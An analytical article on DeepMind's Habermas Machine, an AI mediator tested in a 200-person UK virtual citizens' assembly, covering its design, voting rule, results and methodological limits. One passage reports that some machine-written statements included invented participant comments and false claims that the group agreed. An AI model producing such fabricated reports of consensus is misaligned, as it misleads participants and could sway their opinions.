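# Michael Henry Tessler's virtual citizens' assembly test of the Habermas Machine

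## The Habermas Machine and how the assembly was set up

In April and May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the virtual citizens' assembly, an online experiment in political deliberation with 200 residents of the United Kingdom. Participants worked in small groups and wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. An AI system, the Habermas Machine, then turned each group's opinions into a group statement, a short text expressing the members' common ground.

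Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the assembly as one of seven experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). For the other six, the team recruited a convenience sample of UK adults through an online crowdsourcing platform, and people who sign up for paid online studies can differ from the general public in many ways. The team used the assembly to test external validity, meaning whether the results would also hold in a sample that matched the UK population demographically. It therefore kept the procedure of its main crowdsourced experiments and changed the people and the questions.

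### Citizens' assemblies and caucus mediation

A citizens' assembly is a panel of residents, drawn by lot, who learn about a political question, discuss it and make recommendations. The *FAQ* of Mehr Demokratie, a German pro-democracy association, lists four features that such panels share, whatever they are called: random selection, a political topic, discussion in small groups, and a substantive result, usually a set of recommendations. Members normally read briefing material and question experts before the discussion. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large assemblies for national decisions. Austria's 2022 climate assembly, the Klimarat, is an example of the usual scale. The organisers selected 100 Austrians by lottery, and 84 took part over six weekends (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*).

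The DeepMind assembly lasted three hours in all and mainly imitated the deliberation phase. It had no fact-finding or expert testimony, which affects how far its results apply to real assemblies.

Members of an ordinary assembly talk to one another, but the Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which each participant communicates only with the mediator, in private. Human mediators do the same when they meet each party to a dispute alone and then propose something everyone might accept. Tessler and colleagues thought private mediation could avoid several weaknesses of open debate: some people get more of a hearing than others, some adopt extreme positions to increase their influence, and the wish to please or to stay loyal to one's own side can harden opinions. They also acknowledged that people who never meet cannot read one another's expressions or build relationships.

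The system's name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under idealised conditions would come to agree.

### A round of deliberation

A group discussed one question per round, and each round took about 15 minutes. Participants first spent five minutes privately writing a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. These paragraphs averaged 65 words across the study, and most people gave both a position and a reason for it.

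The Habermas Machine used these paragraphs to generate several candidate group statements (four, according to Dong and colleagues, who reanalysed the assembly's data). Participants rated every candidate on two seven-point scales, one for personal agreement and one for quality, so they could mark a statement as well argued while rejecting its conclusion. They also ranked the candidates from best to worst, and a ranked-choice count of these rankings determined the winner.

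The winning statement went back to the group, and each member wrote a critique of it, again in private. Members could object to its position, ask for a missing point or simply approve. The machine then generated a new set of statements from the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. Members rated and ranked the revised statements as before, and the same counting rule determined the winner.

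At the end, each participant chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. Participants then completed a short survey on whether their views had changed.

Each question had a position statement, a one-sentence policy claim, which participants rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" before the first round and after the last. The difference between the two ratings is the study's basic measure of opinion change. Participants knew throughout that an algorithm had generated the group statements.

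### How the machine produces a statement

The Habermas Machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), writes candidate statements. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is a reward model that estimates how much a particular person would agree with a statement, given what that person has written.

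To produce one group statement, the large model generates 16 drafts. The reward model scores each draft separately for every group member, which gives a predicted ranking for each person. The voting rule combines these rankings to choose the winning draft. The machine repeats the whole procedure to produce several candidates, so each candidate has already won a simulated election among 16 drafts before the participants vote. If the machine ran once for each of the four candidates, it wrote 64 drafts at each stage of a round, and the group saw four of them.

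The DeepMind team trained both models on data from earlier sessions in which 2,473 crowdsourced participants, in 578 groups, discussed 1,630 questions. The team fine-tuned the large model, meaning they trained an existing model further, on group statements that participants had rated highly for quality. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplement, the team did this in three rounds, each with new participants and about 5,000 examples, and used a machine-written statement only if its quality ratings averaged more than 5 out of 7.

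The reward model learned from rankings. Participants in the training sessions ranked four statements at a time, and the team broke every ranking down into pairs, six for each set of four. It then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives statement *a* the score r(a) and statement *b* the score r(b) for some participant, the predicted probability that this participant prefers *a* is

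exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates two at a time. Suppose a group of five is discussing the minimum wage, and the machine has only three drafts. Draft A calls for an immediate rise, draft B for a gradual rise with help for small firms, and draft C for no change. The predicted rankings are as follows.

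| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | A | B | C |
| Two members | C | B | A |
| One member | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts in pairs. Three members prefer B to A (the two who want no change and the one whose favourite is B), and three prefer B to C. B wins because it beats each rival by three to two, and a draft that beats every rival always wins under the Schulze method. This property suits a search for common ground, since a statement can succeed as the acceptable second choice of people who disagree.

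Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Suppose two members rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its victories. B beats C directly with strength four, while the only chain from C back to B runs through A and has strength three, so C is eliminated. The strongest chains from A to B and from B to A both have strength three, so a tie-break has to decide between them.

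Some drafts may also be nearly identical, since all 16 come from the same model and the same opinions. If only first choices were counted, two such drafts could split their supporters and let a less popular one win. The Schulze method avoids this problem. For example, if the machine produced a second draft almost identical to B, and all five members ranked the two next to each other, B or its near-copy would still win.

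An earlier DeepMind system, from 2022, combined predicted scores instead of rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach assumes one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, which may reward people who exaggerate. A ranking counts the same however strongly its author feels. The paper also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the endorsement its statements received. The number of drafts is adjustable. The paper gives 32 as an example, but the 2024 study used 16.

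Tessler and colleagues judged their system better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they prompted without further training. According to *habermas machine*, their test measured how well each model predicted participants' rankings, but did not compare statements written by the two systems. As of 2026, both models are several generations old.

### Recruitment, sessions and questions

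The Sortition Foundation, a UK non-profit with experience of running citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 participants by stratified random selection. Organisers divide the population by traits such as age and region, give each category a quota of places, and draw people at random to fill the quotas. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, an earlier body with 110 seats. About 80 percent of the UK population lives in urban areas, so 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural ones. The organisers selected these members from 1,727 volunteers. Quotas can correct such a pool only for the traits they cover, and not for whatever makes some people volunteer and others decline.

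The traits for the DeepMind assembly were age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and geographic region. (The article's methods section lists income instead of socioeconomic status.) Political leaning was not among them, so the sample could match the population on all five traits and still be to the left or right of it. The Sortition Foundation drew the sample. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes the foundation as an opponent of electoral democracy that advocates decisions by randomly selected panels.

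The assembly met online for one hour a week over three weeks and discussed three questions at each session. Groups in the crowdsourced experiments had discussed different questions, but every assembly group discussed the same nine so that the researchers could see whether groups that had no contact with one another moved in the same direction.

The nine topics came from a set of questions that the team built by writing 175 samples and using Chinchilla to generate 10,000 more in the same style. About 5,500 remained after a review for safety, clarity and the potential to stimulate varied discussion. The team then chose topics that crowdsourced participants in the training sessions had rated as highly important, so the machine had probably encountered similar discussions in training. The assembly's members had no say in the choice. Tessler and colleagues examined unfamiliar subjects separately,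 using 12 topics that they had kept out of the training data.

The table summarizes each question and gives the number of rounds Dong and colleagues could use after cleaning the public data. They left out the internet question because it asks for a judgement rather than a policy, so they refer to eight topics in their main text.

| Topic | Question for the groups | Usable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons | Whether to try to reduce the number of prisoners | 41 |
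| Minimum wage | Whether to raise it | 41 |
| Asylum | Whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 38 |
| National pride | Whether to do more to encourage it | 38 |
| Childcare | Whether the state should provide it free to everyone from birth | 38 |
| Retirement age | Whether to raise it from 66 to 68 | 38 |
| European Union | Whether the UK should apply to rejoin | 37 |
| Climate | Whether the UK should aim for net zero emissions by 2050 | 36 |
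| The internet | Whether it has been good for humanity on balance | Left out |

The *Science* article does not state the number of groups or the attendance at each session, and it puts the demographic tables in its supplement. The public data allow a partial reconstruction. Two hundred people in groups of five would make 40 groups and, over nine questions, 360 rounds. Dong and colleagues found 344 rounds, or about 38 per question. They also list 1,720 participants, but that figure is 344 multiplied by five. It counts each person once per round, so someone who attended all three sessions is counted nine times.

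Not every group was full. Forty-one groups completed the prison question, which would have required 205 people at five per group, more than the assembly had. In the ratings of the winning statements, 710 of 3,060 entries have no agreement rating and are labelled "MOCK". Dong and colleagues take this label to mark a control condition, but the *Science* article describes no control condition in the assembly, and the entries may instead be placeholders for absent members. If so, fewer than four people on average rated each winning statement.

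Another reanalysis, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026), reports 174 rounds with exactly five participants in what it describes as the assembly's data. It also says that participants voted on one another's opinions and that one question concerned the voting age, but neither is true of the assembly. Participants did rate one another's opinions in a separate crowdsourced experiment, and the figure of 174 may come from that experiment.

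### The comparison with human mediators

The study's best-known result, that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, comes from an experiment separate from the assembly. Tessler and colleagues ran it with 439 crowdsourced participants in 75 groups. Each group was designed for six people. One member, chosen at random, acted as mediator and wrote group statements based on the others' opinions. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their base pay for statements their group preferred. *habermas machine* calls them untrained, which the article contradicts.

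In each of four rounds, the group saw one statement by its human mediator and one by the Habermas Machine. The group had only its members' existing knowledge of the issue to draw on. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent, and they endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements. Length affected the ratings, but the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for it. A separate panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

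The experiment with human mediators had no critique phase, so it compares only first statements. It does not show how well a person would have done after seeing the group's objections, or how a professional mediator would have compared at either stage. The assembly had no human mediators, and its members judged the machine's statements only against other statements by the machine.

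## How far the groups moved toward agreement

People can prefer one statement to another and still disagree about the issue as much as before. Tessler and colleagues therefore used the before-and-after ratings of the position statements to check whether members of the same group had moved to the same side.

### Measuring group agreement

Group agreement is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of a group on the two sides of a position statement. If a group has n members, of whom A agree to any extent and D disagree to any extent, then

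group agreement = 100 × |A − D| / n.

In a group of five, a three-to-two split gives 60 percent minus 40 percent, or 20 points. A four-to-one split gives 60 points, and five to none gives 100, which counts as unanimous. Members who choose the neutral midpoint count toward the group's size but not toward either side, so a group with four supporters and one neutral member has 80 points.

The measure of group agreement counts only which side of the midpoint each person is on, so it may not change when people become more moderate. Suppose three people in a group agree with a statement and two disagree. If one of the two moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", group agreement rises from 20 points to 60. If one instead moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", it stays at 20, although both moves cover two steps on the seven-point scale. A group of five neutral people scores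 zero, even though they all hold the same view.

### Results from the crowdsourced cohorts

Group agreement rose in all three of the main crowdsourced cohorts, which included 1,692 people in 349 groups. Tessler and colleagues estimated the average rise at 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, or about eight points overall. When one person in a five-person group switches to the larger side, agreement rises by 40 points, so the overall average equals one such switch for every five group discussions.

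The share of unanimous groups in the first cohort rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, with similar increases in the other two cohorts. These percentages cover only rounds in which all five members were present before and after deliberation.

In the surveys at the end of each round, participants reported no change in their views 60.3 percent of the time, a move toward the group opinion 30.1 percent of the time, and a move in some other direction 4.6 percent of the time. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view.

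The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But people who were already coming round to the others' view would probably also like a statement that expressed it, so the shift could have caused the endorsement.

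Group statements also show members what the others think, and this alone might bring people closer. To test this, the DeepMind team recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement in this opinion-exposure cohort changed by −0.5 points, with a standard error of about one point. This result is indistinguishable from no change and rules out a rise of eight points. The change also differed significantly from that in the mediated cohorts (P = 0.0058).

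These participants only read and rated written opinions, although the summary of the *Science* article describes them as having "directly exchanged views, unmediated". They had no conversation, and their sessions had no critique phase. In this experiment, reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together, but an ordinary discussion might have brought them closer.

There is some evidence that groups can converge without an AI mediator. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 391 three-person groups in the United States that discussed a policy by text chat without one. In the groups that had only watched an unrelated video beforehand, the distance between the two most extreme opinions shrank during discussion by an average of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This is a different measure from group agreement,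 so the size of the change can't be compared with the assembly's.

The mediator may not have to be a machine for groups to move toward agreement. In the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, and they suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible. According to *habermas machine*, the human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. But every group saw statements from both, so it is hard to credit either with the change.

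### Results from the assembly

The assembly's members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and group agreement again rose significantly. Tessler and colleagues call this "the same significant increase" but do not give its size in the article itself. The average rise of eight points and the percentages of unanimous groups come from the crowdsourced cohorts, so the assembly's rise could have been larger or smaller.

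Dong and colleagues counted 307 usable rounds on the eight policy questions. In 104 of them, no group members started on opposite sides, so group agreement could rise only if neutral members took a side. The other 203 rounds started with at least one member on each side.

### Convergence within groups and shifts across groups

The researchers could also compare groups because the whole assembly shared a set of questions. Based on Habermas's theory, they had reason to expect the groups to move in the same direction.

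Members of each group can converge without changing the overall balance of opinion across groups. Suppose one group of five starts with three people in favour of a policy and two against, and another starts with the reverse. If each group adopts its majority's view, both become unanimous and group agreement rises from 20 points to 100, but overall support stays at five out of ten people.

Overall support can also change while group agreement stays the same. If both groups start with two members in favour and three against, and one opponent in each changes sides, overall support rises from 40 to 60 percent, but group agreement remains at 20 points.

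A shift shared by all groups can also raise group agreement even if members don't influence one another. Suppose nobody is neutral, and organisers draw groups of five at random from a population in which 60 percent agree with a position statement. Average group agreement will be about 40 points. If support in the population rises to 75 percent, the average will rise to about 55 points.

These are the percentages for the assembly's prison question, so part of the rise in group agreement may reflect the shared shift. On asylum, where support rose from 39 to 51 percent, the same calculation gives a fall from about 41 points to 38, because the sample ended almost evenly divided.

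### The nine questions

Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a shared shift on five of the nine questions. Each percentage in the table is the share of participants on one side of the position statement, regardless of how strongly they held their view.

| Position statement | Before | After | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agreed | 75% agreed | P < 0.001 |
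| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agreed | 51% agreed | P < 0.001 |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% agreed | 57% agreed | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agreed | 85% agreed | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% agreed | 80% agreed | P < 0.05 |
| Provide free childcare for everyone from birth | 33% opposed | 41% opposed | Not significant (P = 0.156) |
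| Apply to rejoin the European Union | No figures in the article | No figures in the article | No change |
| Raise the retirement age from 66 to 68 | No figures in the article | No figures in the article | Not among the five shifts |
| The internet has been a net positive for humanity | No figures in the article | No figures in the article | Not among the five shifts |

The significance tests use the full seven-point ratings. The average rating rose by 0.58 points on prisons and 0.51 on asylum, and fell by 0.19 on childcare. The share in favour of encouraging national pride grew by 15 percentage points, as much as on prisons, but the ratings gave weaker evidence of a change. This may be because many people moved only a short distance across the midpoint.

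Tessler and colleagues describe these question-by-question analyses as exploratory, which normally means researchers did not commit to them before seeing the data. They say they registered the primary analyses of all seven experiments in advance, but none of the five registrations in the article's reference list mentions the assembly in its title.

Testing nine questions also increases the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no opinions had really shifted, the probability of at least one significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056.

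The prison and asylum results pass this stricter test easily. Their t statistics, 4.1 and 3.8, correspond to P values of about 0.00005 and 0.00015. For national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, Tessler and colleagues report only that P was below 0.05, and they call the evidence "more marginal". P could be 0.04 or 0.004 in each case, so readers cannot tell from the article whether any of the three passes.

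Even so, opinion probably did move on at least one of these three topics. If the tests on the seven questions other than prisons and asylum were independent, the chance of three or more false positives would be about 0.4 percent. They are not fully independent, because the same people answered every question.

Agreement on Brexit did not change, which the researchers attribute to entrenchment. At a talk in Boston in February 2025, a political scientist asked Tessler about attitude change on deeply polarised topics such as Brexit. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report by one of the talk's organisers, Tessler replied that the shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

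Entrenched views could plausibly explain the Brexit result, but entrenchment does not predict the other results very well. Asylum is also among the most divisive subjects in British politics, yet it produced one of the two clearest shifts. The researchers do not report a measure of how entrenched each issue was beforehand, so they could only identify the entrenched ones from their own expectations or the results. The flat average on Brexit could also hide movement, since some groups may have converged in favour of rejoining the EU while others converged against it.

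### The test for AI bias

All five shifts were toward agreeing with the position statement. A machine that tended to write affirmative statements could produce this pattern, so Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the statements explained it.

Tessler and his colleagues used the language tool Sentence-T5 to convert each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they embedded one sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They scored how far every other text leaned toward yes or no by its place along this line. They calculated the fraction of a group's statements that leaned further toward yes than the group's median opinion, and checked whether a higher fraction predicted that more members would move toward yes.

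The estimated relationship was positive but not significant (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, P = 0.152). In the 2024 article's summary, the researchers conclude that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report only finding no statistical relationship, which the test better supports.

The result was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both variables run from 0 to 1, as their descriptions imply, the estimate of 0.11 means that the share of members who moved toward yes would be 11 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group whose statements never did. At the upper end of the interval, the difference would be 25 points. The shifts the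 test was meant to explain were between 5 and 15 points.

The embedding scores are also imprecise. In the crowdsourced cohorts, the scores for participants' written opinions accounted for 41 percent of the variation in their ratings. Random error in a predictor usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The test also depends on differences between rounds. If the machine leaned the same way in every group that discussed prisons, that bias would move them all in one direction, but comparing those groups would reveal little.

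A statement can also influence people in ways a yes-or-no score would miss. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the machine proposed that the government increase turnout without coercion, a compromise no participant had suggested.

Dong and colleagues found a statement in the assembly's data that there is much evidence that prison harms prisoners and has no benefit for the wider community. The same statement also includes supposed comments from participants, such as "The group worked really well together", and a claim that nobody strongly disagreed with the majority. Dong and colleagues cut material of this kind from 29 statements. If members saw these passages, the false reports of harmony could have encouraged them to agree.

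The results count against a simple political slant. In British politics, people usually associate fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero with the left, but not national pride. Support for free childcare, another left-wing policy, did not increase.

### The missing comparison group

Tessler and colleagues do not report any assembly group that considered the nine questions without the machine. The opinion-exposure cohort partly compensates for this when judging convergence within groups, because its members also rated their positions twice and their group agreement did not rise. It is less useful for judging the shifts across groups, because the crowdsourced groups did not all discuss the assembly's nine questions.

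In the American experiment, Li and colleagues assigned participants at random to prepare for their discussion with an AI chatbot, with written prompts, or by watching the unrelated video. On average, participants became more opposed to police use of live facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, each by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Views on ending federal funding for public broadcasting stayed the same. The direction of change did not differ between the three conditions, so people in separate groups moved the same way on two of the three policies whether or not they had used AI.

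Li and colleagues also recorded how much ratings vary without discussion. Among those who watched the video, 17.4 percent changed their rating between the video and their discussion, and 6.4 percent switched between support, neutrality and opposition. If such changes were random, they would mostly cancel out across a sample, so they are unlikely to explain a rise from 60 to 75 percent on prisons.

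A more serious alternative explanation is that writing about an issue for five minutes could lead many people to the same considerations. To separate this effect from that of mediation, the organisers would have needed some groups that wrote about the same nine questions but never saw a group statement. To learn whether the machine moved opinion further than an ordinary conversation, they would also have needed groups that discussed the questions directly.

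## Whether minority critiques changed the group statements

Group agreement can rise because a mediator finds a position both sides can accept or because the minority gives in. Tessler and colleagues argue that the Habermas Machine's statements did more than reflect the majority view, because the revised versions incorporated critiques from people who disagreed. Nearly all their figures on this point come from the crowdsourced cohorts.

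### One exchange from opinions to revision

The *Science* article reproduces a winning revised statement from the assembly, and its supplement gives the opinions and critiques that statement was based on. The supplement also contains the session on compulsory voting, which was not part of the assembly. *habermas machine* follows that session through each stage.

The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. The new statements produced after the critiques all differed from the first winner only in minor details. Four of the five participants ultimately opposed fines for people who do not vote, and the fifth still disagreed. The dissenter had stopped taking part by the critique stage, so the machine may not have received a minority critique.

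The session was also unusual because the researchers were comparing four methods of writing the candidate statements, whereas the full machine normally writes them all. A version without the simulated election wrote the winning revision. One modified session is a poor guide to what critiques usually achieve, so the main evidence comes from measurements across hundreds of groups.

### Measuring minority weight

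Minority weight is an estimate of how much the minority's opinions shape a group statement. It uses the same embeddings, and the same line from "disagree" to "agree", as the test for AI bias. If **x** is the embedding of a text, **d** that of the disagreeing sentence and **a** that of the agreeing one, its place on the line can be written as

position = (**x** − **d**) · (**a** − **d**) / |**a** − **d**|².

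The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. On this scale, the disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing sentence scores 1.

The researchers divided each group into a majority and a minority according to the members' initial ratings of the position statement. They then modelled the group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' opinions, with weights that add up to 1. The minority weight is the sum of the weights on the minority's opinions. In simplified form,

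statement = (1 − m) × majority position + m × minority position,

where m is the minority weight.

A single statement gives one equation with up to five unknown weights, so the researchers had to pool many groups. They estimated the weights separately for each kind of split, such as four against one or three against two, and averaged the results. The final figure is an average, so the minority in any particular group may have had much more influence or none.

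Ninety-six percent of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions on this line. That fits the idea that a statement is a mixture of the group's opinions, but the standard is easy to meet in a divided group, where the two most extreme opinions may be far apart.

### Results from the crowdsourced cohorts

In the three main cohorts, about 77 percent of rounds (803 of 1,047) began with people on both sides of the issue. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group. Their weight in the first statements was 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, but it rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, which was more than their share of the group.

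If the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the line and the minority's average 0.2, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the first statement at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.63. A weight of 0.36 puts the revised statement at about 0.58. It has moved toward the minority but is still on the majority's side of the midpoint.

The revised weight of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.03, so its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.30 to 0.42. The minority's influence beyond its share of the group could therefore be very small or almost twice the estimate. The reported t statistic of 2.64 appears to compare the revised weight with that share. The article does not report a direct test of the change between the first and revised statements.

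Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the machine revises it to be closer to the minority's view. They don't think the statements were merely switching from the majority's side to the minority's, because the groups preferred the revised versions.

The outside raters' judgements fit the estimate for first statements. They rated the machine's statements better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in including the minority's. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes the same contrast. The raters did not judge the revised statements, where the minority's weight was higher.

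Language models do not reliably provide even proportional representation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from US participants and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. An automatic judge trained on people's ratings scored the summaries. The finding does not apply directly to the Habermas Machine, because the models were general-purpose and summarised larger sets of opinions with no critique stage. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study in calling for more research on how to represent diverse views without creating a false consensus.

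### Whether the critiques caused the improvement

When participants made their final choice between the two winning statements, they preferred the revised one 68 percent of the time in the first cohort, 64 percent in the second and 66 percent in the third. The preference remained significant after the researchers controlled for statement length. Minority members were too few to produce these figures alone, so many people in the majority must also have preferred the revisions.

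People may like a revised statement simply because they see it last, or because they have put work into it. To test this, the DeepMind team recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then rated and ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not.

The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, again after the researchers controlled for length (b = 0.34, standard error 0.12). If this coefficient is in log-odds, as in the comparison with human mediators, it corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1. In the main cohorts, the odds were about 2 to 1. The two comparisons differ, but part of the preference in the main cohorts may have come from effort, order or having a second draft.

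This experiment is good evidence that critiques made the statements more acceptable, but it does not show whose critiques were responsible. Majority members wrote critiques too, and a request for clearer wording or an extra example could improve a statement for everyone without moving it toward the minority's view.

The minority-weight analysis has the opposite weakness. It measures movement toward the minority, but it can't isolate the effect of the critiques because it compares first statements with revised ones. The machine also had the winning first statement to work from when it wrote the revisions, and a second draft might move toward the middle even without critiques. The researchers could separate these explanations by calculating minority weight for both sets of statements in the 245-person experiment, but the article does not give those figures.

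### Results from the assembly

Assembly members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones. Tessler and colleagues show this in a chart but give no percentage in the text. The assembly had no groups whose revisions ignored the critiques, so the preference could partly reflect the order in which members saw the statements or the effort they had put in.

The article reports no minority weight for the assembly. Its summary describes the machine's use of minority critiques and then says that "these results" were replicated in the assembly, but the results the article reports for the assembly are high endorsement, the preference for revisions and the rise in group agreement. Its embedding analysis of the assembly tested whether statements leaned toward "agree", not whether they leaned toward the minority. A statement can do both if most of the group disagrees.

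The figures of 0.29 and 0.36 come from the crowdsourced cohorts. The assembly used the same machine and procedure, so its minority weights may well have been similar. The researchers have published the assembly's data, which others could use to calculate its figures.

### Movement toward the majority

The revised statements moved toward the minority, but participants more often moved toward the majority. In the crowdsourced cohorts, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Ratings on the seven-point scale also shifted toward the majority's position on average.

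The gap matters more than its modest size suggests, because random changes of mind would normally favour the minority, which has fewer members to lose. Suppose four members are on one side and one is on the other, and each has a 10 percent chance of switching. The minority would grow in about 31 percent of such groups and the majority in only about 7 percent. The majority's growth in the actual cohorts suggests that people in the minority were considerably more likely to switch than people in the majority.

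Tessler and colleagues tested whether participants had moved toward the majority simply because they had read several statements that supported it. They adapted their test for AI bias to use the fraction of statements that leaned toward the majority. This fraction did not significantly predict movement toward the majority (b = 0.058, standard error 0.07, P = 0.37). They conclude that the contents of the statements, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view, must have caused the change.

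The test does not establish that much, because its confidence interval, from about −0.08 to 0.20, does not rule out a real effect of exposure. People may also have moved because they realised they were outnumbered. The opinion-exposure cohort is some evidence against this explanation, because its members read one another's opinions and did not converge. However, a statement presented as the group's common ground may put more pressure on a dissenter than separate opinions do. In the study's surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, but the researchers' 2026 account of these answers does not separate the minority from the majority.

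A group statement can move toward the minority's view while people move toward the majority's. Opponents may find a majority proposal easier to accept if it includes a concession to them. Whether this counts as successful mediation depends partly on whether the concession answered their actual objections, which minority weight does not measure.

### What the position score leaves out

One member might oppose a higher minimum wage because it could force small firms to close. One revised statement might recommend a gradual rise with help for small firms, while another might recommend a rise and add that some members are opposed. Both could have the same position on the line between "disagree" and "agree", but only the first addresses the objection. The embeddings contain other information about the texts, including their reasons, but the researchers don't use it to calculate the position score.

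A vague revision can also look like a gain for the minority. With the majority at 0.8 and the minority at 0.2, a statement at 0.5 has a minority weight of 0.5, whether it is a careful compromise or says only that the issue is complicated and both sides have good points.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues repeat that the machine gave minorities more than proportional weight after the critiques. They also acknowledge that the embedding measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that are not a simple mixture of the original opinions. In the session on compulsory voting, the machine proposed increasing turnout without coercion, an idea that does not clearly belong to either the majority or the minority.

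Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more direct measure called erasure. It starts with the critiques that participants or organisers consider important, and compares each one with every clause of the revised statement. The penalty for a critique is

importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause).

If the small-firms objection has an importance of 1, the penalty is 0.1 when the closest clause has a similarity of 0.9 to it, and 0.7 when the similarity is 0.3. The statement's erasure score is the sum of the penalties.

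Similarity is also an imperfect measure, because a clause that mentions small firms only to dismiss the concern might still score highly. Zaghouani therefore also suggests removing one contribution at a time and regenerating the text to see which clauses change. This would test the effect of an individual critique, whereas the 245-person experiment tested the effect of all the critiques together. The paper presents the method as a blueprint for future tests.

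### The "tyranny of the majority"

Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements in the crowdsourced cohorts tended to be somewhat closer to the minority than its size would predict. They write that the machine avoided the "tyranny" of the majority, a phrase they trace to Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because an average tendency does not show that the minority was protected in any particular group.

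The voting rule does not protect the minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian". If three members of a group of five rank a draft first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. This applies to the machine's simulated election and to the participants' own vote.

The method's resistance to near-identical drafts can make the problem worse. Chooi and colleagues imagine a machine that produces 99 neutral statements and one insulting a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins.

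They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no member or coalition of members can block. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer enough of the same alternatives to it, and a larger coalition needs fewer alternatives. With 16 drafts and five members, one person could block their three least favourite drafts, because they would prefer at least 13 others to each. Two people together could block a draft if both preferred the same ten others to it.

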